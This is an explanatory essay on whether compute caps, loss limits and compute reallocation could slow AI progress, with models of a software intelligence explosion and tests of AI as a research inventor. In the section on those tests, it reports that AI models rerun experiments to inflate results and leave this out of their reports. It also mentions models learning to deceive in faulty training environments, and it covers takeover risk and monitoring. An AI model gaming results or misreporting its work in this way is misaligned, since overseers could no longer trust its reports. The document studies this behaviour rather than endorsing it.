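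Barnett, who works at MIRI, compiled the catalogue of 36 pretraining improvements partly to find out whether a cap on compute would slow such research without banning it. About half of the improvements would have been possible under a cap set at either GPT-2's training compute or eight H100 chips, so Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow the research dramatically. Both limits are extremely strict. At full speed, eight H100s would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

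The two kinds of limit would stop different research. A limit on total FLOP restricts how much calculation a researcher can do over a period such as a month, while a limit on hardware restricts how many chips a researcher can use at once. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no total compute, because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check the result without training a whole model. But some of the nine needed many chips. For example, researchers tested ZeRO, a way of spreading a large model's training across many processors, on hardware with the speed of about 50 H100s. A limit of eight H100s would have prevented that experiment, although a FLOP limit would have allowed it.

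The catalogue leaves out failed experiments and large-scale tests, but it also cannot show how researchers would adapt to a cap. Researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to use fewer. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. They might also turn to methods that need little compute to develop or use, and such methods would undermine the cap.

Caps on computing power may slow progress more in the future. If recent trends continue, the median experiment in 2028 will use about 10²⁴ FLOP, excluding experiments that need almost no computing power, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks limits at those levels could slow progress. The catalogue also covers only pretraining, so it gives little evidence about whether limits would slow research on reinforcement learning.

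Barnett similarly concludes that export controls are better suited to preserving a lead in compute than to stopping efficiency gains. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but China probably already has enough hardware to keep discovering new methods. Five of the 17 improvements that the catalogue lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, although Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Export controls can still limit the size of China's training runs and how many copies of a model it can run.

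The US also tried to control the export of trained models. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which placed requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. As training methods improve, more models with a given capability fall below an export threshold, just as they do with a training threshold.

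### How long a cap could last

Forethought replies that a cap may stay effective for longer than the threefold figure implies, with less need for research bans, because many efficiency gains seem to depend on larger runs.

How long a cap remains useful depends heavily on the size of this effect. The table shows how long it would take before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

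| Estimate of efficiency growth | Doubling time | Years until the cap allows today's 10²⁶ FLOP capability |
|---|---|---|
| 10× a year, Epoch AI's informal best guess | 3.6 months | 2.0 |
| 3× a year, the rate MIRI assumes | 7.6 months | 4.2 |
| The MIT estimate for compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 13 months | 7.2 |
| The lower MIT estimate at that scale | 22 months | 12.2 |

Patel and Han's experiments with a fixed budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, which included better data, also imply a doubling time of about 13 months. But 10¹⁸ FLOP is a million times below MIRI's cap. Existing scale-dependent methods help much more in runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody has measured how fast methods would improve if everyone had to stay at that size. Developers could also distil models trained before the cap began.

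Even on the slower estimates, a cap without limits on research would only postpone the capability. But seven years is a long time to improve safety methods or negotiate a better treaty, and a ban on research would be intrusive and hard to enforce. If the cap holds for longer, governments have less reason to ban research at the start.

*AI 2040*, a plan by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes the opposite policy. It would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035 while slowing the development of new methods. Forethought doubts that this would work, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements more valuable and easier to notice.

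Existing methods would improve too. In the earlier illustration, a method's efficiency gain was proportional to compute to the power of 0.25, so a millionfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by about 32, even if nobody discovered anything new for nine years. Efficiency would therefore still rise if a government banned all research on algorithms but compute kept growing.

### Controlling research through its compute

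Limiting access to chips may indirectly slow progress in methods, because companies need chips for experiments and for the AI systems that assist their researchers. In 2026, members of the AI Futures Project developed several proposals based on this idea. Their general aim, which they call "pacing", is to delay when AI reaches a given level of capability.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) presents verified disclosure as a foundation for governance. A company would regularly report how it divides its compute among research, safety work and customers, and independent auditors would need to confirm that it had accounted for all its compute and was using it as claimed.

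In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe how a company could measure how much of its computing power goes to capabilities research. The company first logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what hardware and for how long. It converts different kinds of chip to a common unit, such as hours on an H100. It then classifies each job by whether the work could make AI more capable. Capabilities research includes experimenting with new methods, preparing training data, training stronger models and running AI assistants for any of these purposes. It also includes safety work that improves capability. Larsen and Dean admit that the boundary is hard to define and that many cases are borderline.

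The next step is to move compute from capabilities research to other uses. In the proposal's example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Systems that check for misuse and other research, including safety, each rise from 4% to 11%. The company keeps its chips and can earn more from them, so this costs it less than switching them off would.

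Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15% from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year. They do not expect that to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable, such as *AI 2040*'s plan or MIRI's treaty.

By the square-root rule in Parrack's comparison of the US and China, cutting the share from 64% to 15% would slow research on methods to about half speed, because research compute would fall by a factor of 4.3. Efficiency that would otherwise have tripled in a year would grow about 1.7-fold. But a limit on the share weakens as the company buys more chips. If its total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, capabilities research will be back to its original compute in about a year and a half.

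If eight H100s are enough to develop many useful methods, as Barnett's catalogue suggests, a leading company could still do a great deal with 15% of its chips. The limit would have more effect on experiments that check whether a method still works at large scale, and on AI assistants, which can use as much compute as a company gives them.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had earlier suggested rules that the US government could impose. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%. A company would then have little reason to use that compute to develop valuable new methods, since its competitors could read about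 them.

Another option is to let companies use a model for AI research only after a set period has passed since it finished training, perhaps nine months. The most ambitious option would set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, and have independent assessors enforce it. A company could then reduce its measured risk by choosing a less efficient but safer method. A limit on compute does not reward that choice, but it does not require assessors to agree about probabilities.

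These proposals could slow followers as well as leaders. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Chinese laboratories could still make their own discoveries.

### Limits on pretraining loss

A different approach limits the result of training. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record in a November 2026 article and argued there for using loss as a basis for shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal that developers agree not to pass a limit, based on loss and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

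Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, but he does not know what they will be. The loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the rate Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, and nearly three years at the earlier rate.

A loss limit stops both laboratories in the opening example at the same point, because buying chips and finding a better method both reduce loss. The METR employee who stressed efficiency gains is unsure that loss is exactly the right measure for pacing, but thinks it is much better than compute alone. Mowshowitz also considers loss a good measure to track, as long as nobody relies on it alone.

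Companies would first have to measure pre-training perplexity in the same way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an independent body could fairly easily create a shared test for all the leading companies.

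### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's proposal but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, summarises them.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, as the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general capability, 12 points below o3. A loss limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

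Companies could also worsen a model's measured loss without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues share this concern. They think competent auditors would catch the most blatant cases, but that it may sometimes be unclear whether a change in training was meant to evade the rule or was an ordinary research decision.

Kaplan also objects that a limit could make AI development more dangerous. A company that cannot improve pretraining has a stronger reason to invest in reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If an environment rewards a model for appearing to complete a task, the model may learn to deceive the person who assigned it.

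This objection is stronger the further reinforcement learning can go without better pretraining. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training could turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. Those systems could then probably build still more capable ones despite the limit. Ivanov found that open models gained 6.9 points a year with no fall in loss, which also suggests that a great deal of progress could continue. But if later gains require better pretraining, a loss limit would eventually slow reinforcement learning as well.

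Better methods would also accumulate while the limit was in force. Lorica notes Anthropic's warning that companies could spend the time finding better ways to train. Suppose a limit lasts one year, during which efficiency triples and available compute grows fourfold. The first run after the limit ends could have 12 times the effective compute of the last run before it, so a year's progress would arrive at once. Lifland calls the unused methods a "software overhang". These methods could leak or be stolen before the limit ends, which would help developers who never accepted it.

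Most ways of slowing AI leave resources that could later produce a burst of progress. For example, a company that moves compute from research to customers could quickly move the chips back. Larsen and colleagues argue that a delay is therefore harmful only if the later burst does more damage than the extra time does good, and that governments could lift a limit gradually. They support loss limits on balance, but would support them much more strongly if companies also slowed research on pretraining methods.

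Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the fully trained model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures could support a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after each much stronger model before using it to help build the next. Anthropic and OpenAI compete, so each has an interest in which measure regulators choose. But o3 scored higher despite its higher loss, which is good evidence for Kaplan's first objection, whatever Anthropic's motives.

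### Whether anyone is watching the chips

People often argue that compute-driven progress is safer because large clusters are easy to see. But that visibility provides little protection if nobody inspects the clusters, and current oversight has large gaps.

Europe requires developers to declare their large training runs, but checking the declarations is difficult. Erben and colleagues recommend calculating training compute in two ways. The first multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the fraction of their capacity used. For 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, that gives about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. For a model with 200 billion active parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens, that gives 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These two figures are close, but a large difference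 would justify an investigation.

Finding undeclared training runs is harder. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a register of large clusters, that cloud companies identify their biggest customers, and that the law protect employees who report violations. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Efficiency gains make this check less reliable, because a developer with an excellent new method would look the same as one that had under-reported its compute. It is unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the right to obtain data from cloud companies, and Erben and colleagues expect thorough checking to be difficult without further laws or international agreements.

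In the US, the federal duty to report large training runs ended when the 2023 order was revoked. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on safety standards that include independent audits, but The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. California's law mainly requires companies to publish their safety policies and report incidents. It does not require them to get permission for a training run or disclose how they divide their chips between research and customers.

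OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed loss curves that show progress from better methods, which a count of chips would miss. These disclosures are voluntary, come from two companies, and do not show how the companies achieved the improvement.

Oversight of the two sources therefore differs less today than the physical difference between chips and ideas suggests. Suppose an efficiency surprise carries an 18% risk, while a compute surprise carries a 12% risk if governments use what they can learn about large clusters and a 16% risk if they do not. If there is a one in four chance that they will, the risk from a compute surprise is 15%. The gap between the two risks is then 3 percentage points, half of what it would be with effective monitoring.

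Lifland and colleagues think the US could order its companies to slow down now with very little preparation, though preparation would make the order cheaper and more effective. Leading companies' computing clusters are large, few and already known to their suppliers. A government has no similar way to recover a method that has already been published.

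## Models of AI improving itself on fixed hardware

A laboratory that finds a better training method can use it straight away on every chip it owns. The effect depends on how many chips it has and on whether the improved AI can find the next method by itself. If it can, one efficiency gain could lead to many more without new hardware.

### Hardware overhang

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg set out the basic argument in a 2010 paper, *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*. If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers know how to build human-level AI but are waiting for enough computing power. The first systems are few and expensive, and their number grows only as fast as factories can make chips. If software is the bottleneck, chips become cheaper and more plentiful while researchers look for the right method, and whoever finds it can run a great many copies at once. Nick Bostrom's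 *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses this surplus of computing power, known as a hardware overhang, as one reason why AI might move quickly from human level to far beyond it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company owns 100,000 chips and each copy of an AI that does research needs 50,000 chips to run. The company can run two copies. If a new method cuts the requirement to 50 chips, the company can run 2,000 copies the same day. With the same method, a company with only 1,000 chips could run 20.

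An overhang therefore needs both compute growth, which builds up the stock of chips, and a new method that suddenly makes those chips far more useful. This complicates the view that compute-driven progress is safer because few rivals can copy it. A company that unexpectedly buys ten times as many chips may not look much more dangerous this year, but the next big method will give it ten times as many AI workers as it would otherwise have had. If the method comes first, the number of workers grows over several years as the chips arrive, which leaves more time to react.

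The two bottlenecks differ less for current AI systems, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy. Running it takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion active parameters, using 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days. Its cluster performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second needs 10¹³ FLOP per second, so the cluster could run over a million copies. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, but even at a tenth of the efficiency, the cluster could run more than 100,000 copies. So even if a model can't be trained until a bigger cluster is built, that cluster can then run many copies of it, unless each copy needs an enormous amount of inference to be useful.

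### The returns to research

The number of copies matters most if they can do AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI methods, and the better AI then improves them faster, while the stock of chips stays about constant. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. In the models that economists now use, the explosion might not happen, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

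These models depend on a number called r, the returns to research. As Epoch AI explains it, doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If efficiency also doubles, r is 1, and if it quadruples, r is 2. Researchers usually estimate r from growth rates:

r = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

The inputs are staff, compute for experiments and, increasingly, compute for AI assistants. Growth rates are logarithmic, so if efficiency triples in a year, its growth rate is ln 3 per year.

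Suppose AI does all the research, chips stay fixed, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research the AIs do in a month. If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but the AIs are working twice as fast, so it takes 0.71 times as long (1.41 / 2). If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research, and therefore twice as long. The table starts with a doubling that takes six months.

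| Doubling of efficiency | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 4.2 | 6 | 12 |
| Third | 3.0 | 6 | 24 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 6 | 48 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 6 | 96 |
| Total | about 17 months | 2.5 years | 15.5 years |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. When r is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate.

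Taken literally, the r = 2 column shows efficiency becoming infinite in less than two years, which is impossible. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that efficiency can only become infinite in a finite time if the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If every round includes a three-month training run, efficiency can still rise extremely fast, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time. Efficiency must also have some physical limit, though nobody knows what it is. James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts one estimate, based on the Chinchilla scaling law, which implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

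AI could also improve its own hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) describes an explosion driven by software as faster and harder to govern than one that needs new chips and factories. New factories take years to build, and governments can see them and control what they ship. A software-driven explosion could happen inside one company, on chips that regulators had already counted.

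### When an efficiency surprise raises r

Published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. An unexpectedly large efficiency gain supports the higher estimates only if research inputs did not grow just as fast.

| Case | Efficiency growth in a year | Growth in research inputs | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 3× | 3× | 1.0 |
| Surprise with the expected inputs | 10× | 3× | 2.1 |
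| Surprise with equally fast input growth | 10× | 10× | 1.0 |
| Surprise with even faster input growth | 10× | 30× | 0.7 |

In the second row, researchers got much more out of the same effort, and that would probably continue if AI took over the work. In the last two rows, the company mainly increased its effort. In a software explosion, that growth in effort would have to come from the AIs themselves, without more staff or chips.

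The inputs are hard to measure now that AI assistants do some of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* weights the growth of each input by its share of research spending. Suppose staff and experiments are 90% of spending and both triple in a year, while AI assistants are the other 10% and grow a hundredfold. Total inputs then grow about 4.3-fold (3^0.9 × 100^0.1), so efficiency must also grow 4.3-fold to keep r at 1. The spending shares are invented, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. Some of the recent acceleration may therefore reflect a much larger research effort, with no change in r.

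Delays between research and release can also distort the estimate of r. If gw is right that OpenAI released two years of accumulated research in early 2026, the resulting efficiency gain should be compared with two years of input growth. If inputs tripled each year, a tenfold gain gives an r of 1.05. Comparing the same gain with only one year of input growth gives 2.1, which would wrongly suggest that an explosion was likely.

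Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% with a software explosion and 10% without one. A forecaster who thinks an explosion is 20% likely puts the overall risk at 16%. If efficiency then improves unexpectedly fast while inputs grow at their usual rate, and the forecaster raises the likelihood of an explosion to 35%, the overall risk rises to 20.5%. If inputs grew as fast as efficiency, the forecaster doesn't have this reason to raise the estimate, though the new model may still be dangerous for other reasons.

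### Whether research would run out of compute

AIs doing research would still have to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, a laboratory could soon have far more ideas than it can try, and extra researchers would add little. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) report that experts disagree wildly about how much faster AI would progress with a million AIs that were all better than the best human researchers.

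Much of the disagreement is about how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which appeared earlier in the argument about spending on AI. The table uses the standard model with a constant σ, equal weight on researchers and experiments, and a fixed amount of compute for experiments.

| Increase in researchers | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 1 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
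|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 1,000,000× | 2× | 1,000× | about 250,000× |

When σ is below 1, researchers and compute are complements, and even a million times as many researchers can at most double the effort. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from each one.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ by fitting two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and researchers were good substitutes in one model but strong complements in the other, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. The result therefore depends on whether small experiments remain informative as AI models grow, a question on which Josephson and Davidson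 also disagree. A laboratory could learn more by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. Because that would be expensive, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests surveying research managers about how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

The value of σ also affects whether unexpected efficiency gains or unexpected compute growth should cause more worry. If thinking can replace experiments, a laboratory with a modest cluster could start an intelligence explosion, and good evidence of a high r would be alarming wherever it appeared. If it cannot, the size of the cluster limits how far AI research can speed up. Efficiency gains are then less worrying, and an unexpectedly large purchase of chips is more worrying because it raises that limit.

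Research can also stall for reasons other than a lack of chips. AI may be good at improving only some parts of training. Suppose two steps each use half the computing needed to train a model, and AI reduces the amount one of them needs to almost nothing. Total efficiency only doubles, however good AI becomes at that step. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while, then slows.

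A lack of good training data could have the same effect, although AI might learn to build better training environments, which would let it improve without larger training runs. AI might also become much better at tasks a computer can check, such as optimising code, while improving slowly at everything else. This would be less dangerous where causing harm requires broad competence in the real world. It could still be very dangerous in computer security, where a program can often check whether an attack worked.

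### How scale-dependent methods inflate r

Many of the best methods bring larger gains in larger training runs, so past efficiency growth may overstate what researchers could achieve on fixed hardware. In November 2026, Davidson used only invented numbers to work out how much this should lower estimates of r.

In the earlier example, the gain from mixture-of-experts models rises from 1.1× in small runs to 4× at 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that adopted them early and then greatly enlarged its runs would credit its researchers with the 4× gain. During a software explosion, compute would stay about constant, so the same discovery would give only a 1.1× gain. An estimate of r based on the 4× gain would therefore be far too high.

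But Davidson doubts that companies measure progress this way and thinks they probably compare each new model with the one before. In the example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. According to the scaling curve for the 2025 methods, matching the new model with those methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. To remove the effect of compute growth, the company should also test the 2026 methods in a run of the 2025 size.

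| Comparison | Compute used with 2026 methods | Compute the 2025 methods would need | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the 2026 scale | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.3× |
| At the 2025 scale | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.5× |

The gain shrinks much less than in the mixture-of-experts example, because compute grew only threefold between the two models. Anything the company invented before 2025 is already part of the older scaling curve, so the growing advantage from those inventions no longer counts as new progress.

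More frequent comparisons reduce the bias further. If the company compares models every four months, compute grows only about 1.4-fold between comparisons. If new methods also arrive evenly through the year, the bias falls to about a third of its size on a logarithmic scale, and the measured gain over the year is about 2.75×. Davidson thinks companies probably measure progress every few months, and concludes that scale dependence is not a significant obstacle to a software explosion.

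Even a modest correction can matter when r is close to 1. If research inputs tripled in the example, a gain of 3.3× gives an r of 1.1 and a gain of 2.5× gives 0.83, so the correction changes the prediction from an explosion to a fading response. The four-monthly comparison gives 0.92, which is too high but still correctly below 1. These inputs are invented, so the calculation shows only how sensitive the prediction is. Real figures would require companies to publish how their newest methods perform in runs of last year's size.

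The correction also assumes that researchers would have found the 2026 methods without larger training runs. If they noticed some of those methods only because the runs had grown, progress on fixed hardware would be slower than 2.5× a year. However, Forethought suggests that a software explosion that began after training runs had reached 10³² FLOP might find many methods that are useless at 10²⁷. In that case, today's compute growth would make a later explosion more likely, even though it contributes nothing once the explosion has begun.

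Anson Ho of Epoch AI weighed these arguments in February 2026, before Davidson's analysis. Ho thought that earlier work had underestimated efficiency growth, which made its estimates of r too low, and had ignored scale dependence, which made them too high. After weighing the arguments, Ho thought an explosion was less likely than before, but still saw about a 15% chance that efficiency would improve 100,000-fold in a year once AI research is automated.

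### How strong the feedback is now

The simple model assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research. Today it clearly doesn't, because people still do much of the work and experiments still need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists, two of them at METR, therefore splits the feedback into three parts. With chips and human staff held fixed, progress sustains its own acceleration if:

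r × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

The paper sets r at 1, assuming efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year. It measures capability with Epoch AI's index and estimates that the score rises 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). For the product to exceed 1, each additional point has to raise research effort by more than about 15% (1 / 6.5).

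Recent experience suggests a smaller effect. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

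This result depends heavily on r. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's informal best guess, and inputs triple, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so the feedback would already be strong enough. But the economists think the fourfold productivity figure is very likely too high. If AI only doubled productivity, each point would be worth about 4%, which is too little even with the higher r. Speeding up individual engineers also raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because research needs experiments too.

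The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest improvements may be worth more than the earlier ones. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, describe the calibration as a loose first draft in a METR note also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They consider the most uncertain link to be the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

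### Tests of AI as an inventor

More direct evidence comes from asking AI to invent a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI in which models tried to match a recent human discovery they had never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments and improve on a strong existing method.

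OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement. The 15% figure compares results after equal training time. A generous assessment would give Sol 35%, but its method slowed training considerably. Sol also seems to have copied its method from earlier work.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Their private reasoning shows they knew this was misleading, and Sol's report did not mention the repeated runs. If people have to check everything that AIs report about their research, running many such AIs adds much less to research effort than the simple model assumes. The misleading results are also a warning about loss of control, because a laboratory that relied on such work could misjudge how its next model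 behaves.

Newer models did better, but mostly because they had already learned the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning where the method came from. SDPO had probably appeared in its training data. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce SDPO and stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the published result even when Epoch AI gave it the original paper. Models therefore have trouble carrying out research as well as coming up with ideas.

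The test covers only one discovery, and published methods are more successful than most research. Most human teams with the same budget would probably also fail to match the discovery, so a fairer comparison would give several teams the same task. But other tests have found similar weaknesses. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an evaluation by CRUX, a Princeton project, in which AI agents wrote papers on researchers' own questions and the researchers rejected the papers.

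AI does better on narrow optimisation, at least at first. METR measured how well agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Each 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. METR researchers compare this to picking the apples within easy reach. If research in general works like this, running many more copies of the same model would not lead to explosive progress, though a better model might find improvements that these agents could not.

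### What the laboratories report

The leading companies' accounts of their own progress are hard to reconcile. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research in October 2026. It found that AI was automating some parts of the work but people remained involved.

Anthropic reports a larger effect in *When AI builds itself*. Its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company accepts that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity but considers it a sign of acceleration. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, the figure implies coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Mythos Preview made the better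 choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much work AI does. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, its research organisation recorded 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June 2026 agents had still done less work than people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that one OpenAI model post-trained another from a fairly vague prompt. This is a step towards AI building AI, but applying known techniques to a smaller model is easier than inventing a technique that improves the largest one, and SDPO shows how large that difference can be.

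These accounts could all be true. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The project then takes 65% as long as before, so research is only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would be only about 1.7 times as fast. An engineer would notice an enormous change, while a company measuring the capability of its models from year to year might see little, especially if improvements were getting harder to find. For research to go much faster, AI would have to take over the remaining 60%, which includes choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean.
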